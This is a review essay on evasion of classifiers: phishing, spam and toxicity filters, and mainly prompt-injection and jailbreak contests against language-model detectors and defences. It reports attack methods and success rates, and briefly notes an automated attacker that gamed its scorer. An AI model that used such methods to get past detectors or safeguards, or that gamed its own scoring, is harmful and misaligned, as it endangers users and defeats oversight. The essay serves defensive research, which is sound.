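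Wang and colleagues report that all of these reductions are highly significant, but their tests overstate how certain the results are. The tests compare accuracy across 1,000 sets of possible authors, all drawn from the same few writers: 21 in the control group, 27 who hid their style and 17 who imitated McCarthy. When there are 20 possible authors, each set from the control group leaves out only one of the 21 writers. The direction of the results is believable because it matches the original study, but the difference between imitation and translation through Japanese is too small to mean much.

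According to *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), disguising a text by hand is laborious, but fully automated methods are much harder to implement than manual or computer-assisted ones.

The film-review experiment and the validity studies used algorithms from 2018 to 2021, before language models could rewrite a whole passage on request. Most of these algorithms made a text worse by forcing in one word at a time. In *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later summary of the study with 378 participants, Dyrmishi warns that the results predate the recent surge in large language models, whose fluent text may arouse much less suspicion. Wang and colleagues suggest testing large language models as a way to disguise style.

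A language model can rephrase a sentence as freely as a person and submit as many versions as an algorithm, so the low rates of valid attacks found for TextFooler and BAE are a poor guide to how often a model's attacks would be valid. The 170 film reviews would make a good test if the model had the same number of submissions as the people and the same readers judged both sets of attacks.

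## What evaders do against filters in use

The people in these experiments tried to fool a classifier because researchers had asked them to, whereas records from filters in use show what people do when they are trying to steal passwords or sell things. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for optimisation-based attacks among phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector, but found much simpler tricks.

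### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a known brand's website to trick visitors into typing in their passwords. The company's detector used several image classifiers, which compared logos, checked the overall look of the page and searched for login forms. It produced a confidence score, blocked or allowed most pages automatically, and sent uncertain cases to human analysts.

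Apruzzese and colleagues looked at the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 screenshots, stopping when they had found 100 pages that could be adversarial examples, meaning inputs that somebody altered to make a classifier go wrong. The detector was uncertain about the pages they discarded because those pages looked unlike anything in its training data, for example when a site had a new logo.

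These are the tricks they identified in the 100 pages:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered the company's name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
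| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking all disrupt the software that reads text from an image, and phishers have used such methods for decades. Like spammers who write "fr3e", they attack the step that turns the input into features. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that phishers use methods that take little effort and probably don't involve gradients, but say they can't be certain, since only the attacker knows how he made the page.

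### What the sample could miss

The 100 pages don't include the ones that beat the detector most thoroughly. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that a detector of this kind blocks pages with a high phishing score and treats pages with a low score as benign. Only the pages in between go into the analysts' queue, and users can still see them. Biggio and colleagues' attack pushes the score as low as it can, so a page that used it successfully would probably never reach the queue, and neither would a very good handmade page. The table therefore describes partly successful evasions, and the tricks that worked best could be different.

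Looking at screenshots is also a poor way to find some optimisation-based attacks, because an algorithm can change an image by amounts too small to see. The page would then look like any other imitation.

The reviewers also had to infer intent. A logo may be blurry because the phisher copied a small image and enlarged it, without any thought of a detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reused the 100 pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* They point out that they had no access to the detector, so they couldn't check whether the visible trick was what had confused it.

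In one month, the company's detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Half of these included only 100 that looked like deliberate evasion, so the full set contained about 200 if the other half was similar. Both later papers misreport the 9,174 as phishing pages that the detector missed.

Other records also contain few optimisation-based attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors. This is weak evidence about successful attacks, because a victim can only report an evasion that somebody noticed.

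Even if no real attacker computes gradients, some may use other algorithms. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, measures their effect and keeps the best one. This is still an optimisation-based attack, though its results could look just like the results of guesswork.

Attackers may also have no reason to use anything more sophisticated. Suppose a phishing page earns 100 dollars if it gets through. Blurring the logo costs 1 dollar in labour and works half the time, so it nets 49 dollars on average. An automated search costs 50 dollars and works 90 per cent of the time, so it nets only 40 dollars, and the phisher blurs the logo instead. If the company then retrains its detector so that blurring works only 20 per cent of the time, the average for blurring falls to 19 dollars and the search becomes the better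 choice. A lack of sophisticated attacks may therefore mean that the filter is weak enough for simple ones to work.

The result also depends on whether the phisher can reuse the search program. If he spreads its cost over ten pages, it costs 5 dollars per page and brings in 85, so it is more profitable than blurring even against the original detector. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is not the optimisation but building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious pattern in common. That would explain why few criminals use optimisation, but the phishing study has no data on what either method costs them.

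### Filters that don't say what they caught

An attacker in the field often gets much less feedback than the participants in Ke and colleagues' spam experiment. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, describe how Facebook stops spam in four layers:

1. The first layer looks for signs that a program is acting instead of a person.
2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
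3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast.
4. The last examines the content, and this is the classifier that researchers usually attack.

The spammer has to get past all four layers. When Facebook blocks him, he typically can't tell which layer caught him, so he may reword a message when the problem was his account. Facebook may also remove the post, ban the user or wait, and it can respond differently to the same post on different occasions. This probably confuses spammers much as the random reversals confused people in the spam experiment, but Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how often spam gets through.

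This is a problem for algorithms too. Lowd and Meek's search needed thousands of queries, and the first layer is partly there to stop anyone sending many queries in a short time. Testing an attack on the content classifier alone may therefore overstate how much spam would get through the whole system. It would understate the danger if one of the other layers were easier to get past.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which people had much better feedback. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to edit the code without changing how the pages looked. Seven detectors gave each edited page a probability of being phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320 queries (32 per page), 343, 608 and 9,982. The team that used 9,982 probably automated much of its work.

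People with enough skill and detailed feedback can therefore succeed in few queries, but the number of queries doesn't measure the effort involved. The winning team of two finished on day 42, the last day of the contest, while the third-place entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time waiting to see what others did, so the dates don't show how many hours they worked.

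The winners had planned to train copies of the detectors, which takes many queries. They switched to editing by hand when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred queries, because the contest ranked tied teams by query count. If the rules had rewarded speed, they might have kept to the automated attack. Automated attacks could likewise be rare in the field because of attackers' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

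Academic research rarely covers these conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 20 per cent experimented on real systems and 27 per cent never mentioned economics. They want researchers to state what the attacker knows about every part of a system, and to measure the human time an attack takes as well as the number of queries. They still consider it appropriate to study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to using such an attacker to decide which threats a company should deal with first, a decision that requires a forecast.

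### Whether the pages still fool people

A phishing page that evades a detector still has to fool its visitors. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people screenshots of 15 pages each and asked which were phishing. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw pages that had evaded a detector. These included some of the 100 real evasive pages and some that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector.

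| Type of phishing page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real page that had confused the company's detector | 63% |
| Altered by researchers: typos | 85% |
| Altered by researchers: extra images, visible password or new background | 50–56% |

People called only 14 per cent of legitimate pages phishing, so they weren't simply guessing on the ordinary pages. They noticed typos but mostly overlooked changes to images, even large ones. Of the 89 comments the researchers analysed on pages with a new background, only three mentioned the background.

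The real pages may have been easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to evasion. They imitated only eight of the 15 brands in the study and came from a different collection than the ordinary pages. Nobody had a version of each page without its trick, so the comparison can't show how much the trick itself made the page easier to recognise.

Even adding typos can help a phisher. The researchers' detector caught 98 per cent of ordinary phishing pages, and people missed 49 per cent of the ordinary pages they saw. With the detector in place, ordinary pages would therefore deceive about 1 per cent of their intended victims. A page with typos that evaded the detector would deceive 15 per cent. Adding typos would therefore deceive more people if more than about 7 per cent of the resulting pages evaded the detector. Changing the background would deceive even more if it evaded the detector equally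 often, because people miss half of those pages.

Participants in one study knew it was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than ordinary users. Draganovic and colleagues tested 126 people who had not been told that the study was about phishing. Some of the evasive pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others. Most of the pages the company supplied for this study were poorly made, so an attack algorithm that had to keep its pages convincing would be a bad model of the phishers who made them.

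### How spammers' tricks change

Collections of old spam show how evaders respond over several years. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six versions of SpamAssassin, a free filter, the earliest from 2002. SpamAssassin has hundreds of rules, each detecting a particular trick, such as a misspelling of "Viagra". The filter adds up the scores of the rules that match and usually labels a message as spam if the total is above 5.

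The messages came from spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. This avoids one weakness of the phishing data, because a trap collects messages whether or not a filter would have caught them. But the method can count only tricks that SpamAssassin has a rule for.

New rules worked best on spam from around the time of their release and matched less of the spam sent later. The 2007 version performed best of the six, detecting over 65 per cent of the spam from 2006 but under 30 per cent of the spam from 2007. The filter's developers also dropped rules that no longer helped. By the July 2003 version, they had removed 347 of the 655 rules in the 2002 version.

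Calais Guerra and colleagues take this as a sign that spammers notice when a filter detects a trick and then use it less. That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if spammers ignored the filter, because developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its most popular is likely to become less common anyway. In one of their own examples, spammers hid words with HTML, the code that formats web pages and emails. This trick became much more common in 2003 but had begun to decline by the end of that year, before SpamAssassin first included rules against it in its June 2004 version. Other filters may have detected it earlier.

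Spammers kept using some tricks for years after filters could detect them. SpamAssassin introduced a rule against illegal characters in subject lines in 2003. Spammers used these characters less at first, then more than before, and their use fell again only after 2008. Spammers also used old and new tricks at the same time. Even in 2010, the latest version of SpamAssassin was the best version for only about 60 per cent of spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on old mailing software or still believed that their old tricks worked.

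In 2006, Pu and Webb had sorted tricks by whether they died out. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. The shares of SpamAssassin rules in each group were as follows:

| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out or nearly did | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Mixed or highly variable | 39% | 18% |

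Pu and Webb found that about half of the tricks disappeared, and so did Irwin and Friedman, but the agreement may be partly accidental. Pu and Webb hadn't published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which also counts a trick as extinct if it hardly ever appeared in the first place. They also used a newer version of SpamAssassin with many different rules.

Spam as a whole may change more slowly than individual tricks do. In an earlier analysis described by Calais Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan examined 2,500 messages and concluded that most of the variation in spam was unrelated to time and that its reputation for rapid change was a myth. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, studied 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013 and describe spam as continually changing. These findings can both be true, since a spammer can change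 misspellings every month but still be misspelling the names of drugs. Ke and colleagues' synthetic evader couldn't predict when a spammer would switch misspellings, because it learned from attempts against a filter that never changed.

The records also make it hard to separate evasion by people from evasion by algorithms. A person may think of a trick once and then have mailing software apply it to a million messages. A language model could take over more of this work by rewording every copy. The attack is optimisation-based if the spammer uses the filter's responses to choose the next version, but a spam trap records only the resulting text, so researchers can't tell from it whether this happened.

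### Respelled insults

People who post abuse also try to evade filters, and their misspellings are easier to collect because they appear in public. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used such misspellings in *NoisyHate* to test classifiers that detect toxic comments. They took real comments from news sites, used a classifier to find the word that mattered most in each, and replaced that word with a respelling that people had used on social media. The respellings came from a collection made by a program called ANTHRO.

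The respellings repeat letters ("stuppppid"), drop them ("stupd"), replace them with symbols ("5tupid") or mix upper and lower case. Some mixed-case versions add a second meaning, as in "repubLIEcans". Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each respelling was a believable substitute. The final test set had 1,339 remaining comments.

All of these comments were toxic, so a classifier's accuracy is the share it caught. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective API, a widely used tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, caught 81.4 per cent of the original comments and 67.2 per cent of the respelled ones. Changing one word per comment therefore reduced the number it caught by about a sixth. A version of RoBERTa caught 91.5 per cent of the originals, the most of any classifier tested, but under 56 per cent of the respelled comments, so its accuracy on the originals did not indicate how well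 it would handle respellings.

A real abuser could respell several words, check whether the comment got through and try again, so the test may understate how often evasion succeeds. But it contains no evidence that anyone wrote these respellings to get past a classifier. Ye and colleagues told the workers that people also respell words to attract attention or make a joke, and a spelling such as "brooooooo" probably isn't meant to evade a filter.

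Ye and colleagues also tried four published attacks that had once fooled Perspective. One had lowered the score of an insulting comment from 0.84 to 0.20 by adding a letter to "idiot". In 2022, Perspective scored the same altered comment 0.88 and all four above 0.5. Ye and colleagues infer that its developers had learned to stop machine-generated attacks, while human respellings still worked.

Four examples are too few to support this conclusion, and all four were attacks made for an old version of Perspective and replayed against a new one. An algorithm that searched for weaknesses in the new version might still have found some. The human respellings weren't aimed at the new version either, so the test doesn't show which kind of attacker would do better against it.

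Correcting the spelling before classifying a comment would undo many of these changes. The best of four spelling correctors restored 75.5 per cent of the altered comments, but only 32 per cent of those with symbols in place of letters. A simpler corrector restored 81 per cent of these. If Perspective caught restored comments as often as the originals, and the rest as often as respelled comments in general, the best corrector would raise the share of altered comments it catches from 67 to about 78 per cent. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the respellings that a corrector fails to restore are likely to be the ones that the classifier also misses.

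Some groups evade filters by giving an ordinary word a hidden meaning. Spelling correction wouldn't help against these coded words because they are already spelled correctly. The classifier would have to learn the new meaning from how people use the word. An algorithm that swaps words for synonyms wouldn't find such a code, because a code works only if its intended readers already know it.

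## Public contests against the filters of language models

In the film-review experiment, the best algorithm did far better than people, and the spam studies suggested the same pattern. In contests against large language models, people have often done better than algorithms. Most of these contests involve prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page, so that the model does what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked. A detector placed before the model is a classifier that reads this material first and blocks it if it looks like an attack.

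In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, including four detectors, using adaptive attacks developed against each defence. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded in over 90 per cent of test cases. The developers of most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the original evaluations had mostly used old attacks or standard algorithms without adjusting them.

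### Four kinds of attacker

The first attacker used gradients, a method that Nasr and colleagues consider still unreliable on text. As with the spam filters, words can't be changed in small steps, and changing a single word can change a language model's behaviour unpredictably. The method is also slow. In its standard form, it takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to write about 20 word fragments. Nasr and colleagues tried it on only one defence, but it succeeded there in 96 per cent of cases.

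The second attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It wrote an attack, saw the target's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. Training then made high-scoring attacks more likely. The attacker succeeded every time against two defences that train the target on known attacks. In one test, it also learned to score highly by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

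The third was a search that kept a pool of earlier attempts, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write new versions of them, and had another model score the results from 1 to 10. It could use up to 800 queries per case. This is an optimisation-based attack, although a language model writes every version. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategies in its attacks that people hadn't already published.

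The fourth was a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) worked on an ordinary task, and the participant planted text in something the agent would read. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether the attack had worked. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200.

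### Getting past the detectors

Three of the detectors were small neural networks that their developers had trained on harmless text and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. An attack had to get past the detector and still make the agent do the wrong thing. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with two different models behind the detector, and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed:

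| Detector | Prewritten attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

(The success rates for Protect AI leave out some test cases, which may be why one of them is higher than the rate with no detector.)

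PIGuard stopped every prewritten attack, but the search still succeeded in 71 per cent of cases. PIGuard also blocked so much harmless material that the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Without any detector, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini reduced the search's success rate by 25 points, more than any detector except PIGuard achieved for Gemini.

The search used each detector's confidence score and whether the detector had flagged the attack. A real attacker would often have neither, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what would happen in practice. But the contest participants had no confidence scores, and Nasr and colleagues still collected 123 successful attacks under their strictest detector setting. They consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

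### People and search on the same 29 scenarios

The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them within 800 queries. The automated search therefore missed about nine scenarios that a participant had beaten, and so understated the worst-case risk, contrary to what Li, Vorobeychik and Chen had concluded from the spam test.

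Individual people had a much smaller lead over the search, if any. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it did.

Nasr and colleagues report that people as a group also needed fewer queries, with the best participant using as few as 50. This comparison seems to count only that participant's queries. If 300 people had each made 50 queries on a scenario, the group would have used 15,000, nearly 19 times the search's limit.

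The search also had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues say its results vary a lot between runs. If each run had an independent 69 per cent chance of success in every scenario, a second run would raise the total to 90 per cent and a third to 97 per cent. More runs wouldn't help if the search always failed on the same nine scenarios. The actual gain would probably be somewhere between these two cases, so part of the crowd's lead could come from having many independent starts.

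Nasr and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Participants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have submitted the same text repeatedly, perhaps with a script, so an average over all attempts is a poor measure of a skilled attacker's ability. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, whereas the algorithm treated them all alike. The effort behind each query is also hard to compare, because people write attacks slowly but an algorithm can produce hundreds easily.

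### One attempt and a thousand attempts

People in the same contest can look very weak when success is measured per submission. Nasr and colleagues list these rates for 30 combinations of model and defence, and in half of them fewer than 3 per cent of submissions succeeded.

A low rate per attempt is compatible with near-certain success for a crowd. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

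1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a p = 0.3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n = 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95 per cent. With 20 attempts, as in the spam experiment, it is about 6 per cent. The defence is equally strong in both cases, but a defender who sees only the second figure might think it safe.

Real attempts aren't independent, because people who fail often try a slight variation, which is likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were 100 versions each of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea either worked or failed together. The attempts would then amount to only ten independent chances, and the probability of at least one success would drop to 3 per cent. People also learn from the agent's responses, which makes later attempts better than earlier ones. Some targets are also harder than others,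 so an average success rate of 0.3 per cent could mean 3 per cent on one target in ten and zero on the rest.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful without its final reply revealing the attack. Attempts succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Participants succeeded at least once in all 37 scenarios against Gemini, but in only 13 against Claude.

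Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, about 80 per cent of the scenarios, or 30 out of 37, would have had at least one success. The actual number was less than half that, so the successes must have clustered in a few scenarios. Uneven effort is probably part of the reason, since participants could choose which scenarios to work on and the 50 most active users made about 88 per cent of the attempts.

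The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt, because participants could test an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2 per cent. Dividing by only the 67,634 submitted attempts would give 12.8 per cent.

Neither figure measures how well an attack works once somebody has found it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, they worked again on the same model at least half the time. People's attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded one time in 200, but an attacker who reused a successful one could expect it to work far more often. One participant found a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

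An earlier Gray Swan contest followed the same pattern. Gray Swan (2025) reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 per cent, for $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks in a test set built from the contest data succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time against every agent tested.

The success rate per submission can make a defence look harmful. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3 per cent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a detector and 23.8 per cent succeeded with PromptGuard. The rate was also higher with PromptGuard for four of the other five models. A detector that only blocks text can't make an attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted. The prize for the shortest attack gave people a reason to keep submitting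 trimmed versions of attacks that already worked, which raised the success rate without defeating any new challenge.

Three of the 30 rates are 0.0 per cent, although Nasr and colleagues say that participants beat every challenge. Rounding could explain this, since one success in 3,000 submissions would appear as 0.0 per cent. Or the rates may count only attacks after which the agent finished the user's task, which is a stricter test than the one in the main comparison.

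### Other comparisons of people and algorithms

People also did better than automated attacks in an experiment on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its developer's rules. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defences with 240 harmful requests. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. The researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as a success for automation if any of the six worked. On the three defences where they ran both, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined automated rate.

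The human attackers could hold a conversation with the model, while each automated attack got a single message. Over 91 per cent of the successful human attacks took more than one message, so much of the humans' lead may come from this difference. But two of the automated attacks had white-box access, which the humans lacked. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. They also note that human testing costs orders of magnitude more, so limiting both sides to the same budget could change the result.

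The experiment also suggests that automated attacks can rank defences in the wrong order. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than another defence, RR, but people broke CYGNET more often, succeeding on 70.4 per cent of requests. The automated results for CYGNET came from its developers' paper, where every attack failed, so the two sets of tests may have differed in other ways.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* points the other way. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), from the security company Dreadnode, analyses records from a collection of AI hacking challenges. It counts success for each pair of a user and a challenge:

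| Approach | Share of pairs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 47.6% |
| Some manual and some automated sessions | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 76.9% |

Only 3 to 5 per cent of users automated anything. These users were probably more skilled than the rest, and may have written scripts mainly for challenges that suited them. The automated attacks also relied on people to choose the challenge and design the script. The comparison therefore shows that users who automated did better, but not how much automation helped.

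The results of the two contests are more consistent than their headlines. Dreadnode's figures are for individuals, and in the 29 shared scenarios most individuals also did worse than the search. People clearly outperformed the search in those scenarios only when one success by anyone counted as a success for the whole group.

Differences in how researchers judge success make it even harder to compare rates across studies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic evaluators to the same model responses. For 520 responses from Llama 3, one evaluator gave a success rate of 1.9 per cent and another gave 7.7 per cent. The first rated Llama 3 safer than the older Llama 2, while the second rated it less safe. A person who labelled the responses found little difference between the models. A gap between two studies' success rates could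 therefore come entirely from their evaluators.

An evaluator's mistakes matter particularly when an algorithm optimises against it, because the algorithm may learn to exploit them. Attacks on agents are easier to judge, since software can often check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file.

### Whether people still lead

The 2026 contests don't settle whether people still have an advantage over automated attacks. Dziemian and colleagues report no automated attack on their scenarios. They also asked companies to switch off any detectors around their models, so the contest tested only the models. Gray Swan has kept running the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026 and describes a larger three-week contest against agents like those companies use.

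Some contests no longer ask people to write the attacks themselves. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest held in March and April 2026, in which participants submitted 21 attack programs and 20 defence programs, all running on the same language model. Because people designed the programs rather than the individual attacks, we can't tell from the contest whether somebody typing attacks by hand would have done better. In a separate test, a simple attack program made 50 attempts at each of 21 scenarios. It succeeded over 70 per cent of the time in seven scenarios and never in three, so here too an average would hide large differences between scenarios.

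*Render Before Reading* (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Seven hired experts spent 144 hours attacking it, alongside several automated attackers, for about $20,000. The experts wrote 2,894 attacks, about one every three minutes. Of these, 386 worked on at least one model, either as text or as an image, which comes to about $52 per success. At that price, a developer could hardly afford to repeat the testing after every change to a model.

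Newer automated attackers are designed to match the variety of attacks that a crowd produces. *AutoPI* (2026) presents an attacker in which a language model uses a list of attack types to find attacks that differ substantially from one another. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes automated testing at scale through self-play, in which models improve by competing.

In 2025, the best individual beat the search by only about two scenarios, and the search used a model from that year to write its attacks. A stronger model with several runs per scenario could plausibly have erased that lead by now. The crowd's lead may last longer, because hundreds of people with different habits are more likely to include somebody with an unusual idea. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the 29 scenarios with current attackers and give people and programs the same total number of queries.

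### Why the spam result was different

In the spam experiment, 23 per cent of submissions got through without noise, a higher success rate per attempt than in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and defence that Nasr and colleagues list for the language-model contest. But many more people attacked each target in the contest, they could keep trying, and one success was enough.

The algorithms also had a harder problem. The spam filter was linear, but a language model responds to the meaning and order of words, and nobody can directly calculate the best attack on it. The search had to rely on rough scores and another language model's suggestions.

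The open-ended input was an advantage for people. Contest participants could write almost anything, rather than having to preserve somebody else's email. The penalty for length was small, and participants could see how the agent reacted to a failed attack.

The participants also differed. The contest attracted volunteers who wanted to attack language models, let them choose their challenges and offered the winner $8,000, while the spam experiment paid crowd workers at most $5 per task. A spam contest with similar prizes might have found much better evaders.

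The contests also measured success more directly, because an attack counted only if the agent did what the attacker wanted. They are therefore better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, but poor evidence of how often real attacks will succeed. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the whole conversation before the attack and told them exactly which action to aim for. A criminal who plants text on a web page usually knows neither, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

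## Other ways to train on realistic attacks

Li and colleagues tested their retrained spam filter only on old submissions, so nobody had a chance to attack it. Other researchers have trained classifiers on attacks that people wrote for the purpose, on measurements of how people behave when they gain from cheating, on misspellings collected from the web, and on automated attacks that need less computation or are more restricted than usual. Only two of the projects below then had people try to beat the hardened model itself. One model was a classifier that blocks violent sentences in stories, and the other was a program that guessed people's income and other traits from how they used their phones.

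### People who attack the classifier during training

The most direct approach is to pay people to attack the classifier, then retrain it with their successful attacks added to the training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model generated the next sentence of a story from the previous three, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced a new injury to a character. The researchers wanted a classifier that almost never missed an injury, as practice for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

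They attacked and retrained the classifier in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote stories by hand until they had an injury that the classifier scored as very safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got through, which gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements in order of how much each would lower the score. This gave another 4,904.

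The tool works like a greedy search, and the person decides whether the sentence still describes an injury. This is hard to judge. Other contractors labelled only 46 per cent of the handwritten examples as injurious, so many weren't valid attacks.

The researchers then had contractors attack the original and final classifiers, without telling them which one they were facing. These are the average times to find a successful attack:

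| | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining therefore about doubled the work of finding a successful attack. The estimate for attacks by hand is rough, and the true factor could plausibly be from 1.5 to 3.5. A contractor with the tool would still find about 18 successful attacks in an eight-hour day, down from 37.

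Unlike the spam test, this experiment controlled for the amount of training data. Ziegler and colleagues removed an ordinary example for every attack they added. At the thresholds they chose for use, the original classifier blocked 25.5 per cent of harmless sentences and the final one 24.5 per cent, so the retraining doesn't seem to have worked by making the classifier stricter in general. Both missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary text, so a test on ordinary text would have shown no difference between them.

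Testing only on old attacks would also have been misleading, because the final classifier was robust to attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions, but they could still beat it every 26 minutes. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

The successful attacks also seemed to become milder, although only one researcher rated them, using ten examples per classifier. Of these, the worst that the original classifier passed revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that the final classifier passed only implied that somebody's father had died. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, because they had different ideas about where to look. The times in the table may therefore overstate how long a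 more skilled attacker would need.

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues compared their method to earlier work by Dinan and colleagues, who had used people's attacks to make a classifier of offensive language more robust. Projects such as Adversarial NLI and Dynabench had collected similar attacks to evaluate language models. In most of the earlier projects, people could fool the models easily. Redwood's contractors began to struggle after the first retraining, so the researchers built the tool. They also tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. Language models have since become much better at this, as the search that beat most of the detectors in 2025 shows. Developers therefore no longer depend on contractors for varied attacks.

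### What it costs people to game a feature

A designer can measure how hard it is for people to change each feature and train a model that accounts for those changes, instead of collecting attacks. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) presents this method for programs that decide who gets a loan or a benefit. In Kenya, many lenders base credit scores on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits.

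Suppose that each text message adds β points to a person's score, and that sending d more texts than usual costs the person ½cd², measured in the same points. The person gains βd − ½cd², which is largest when

d = β/c

The score then rises by β × β/c, or β²/c. Doubling a feature's weight therefore quadruples the points people gain by gaming it.

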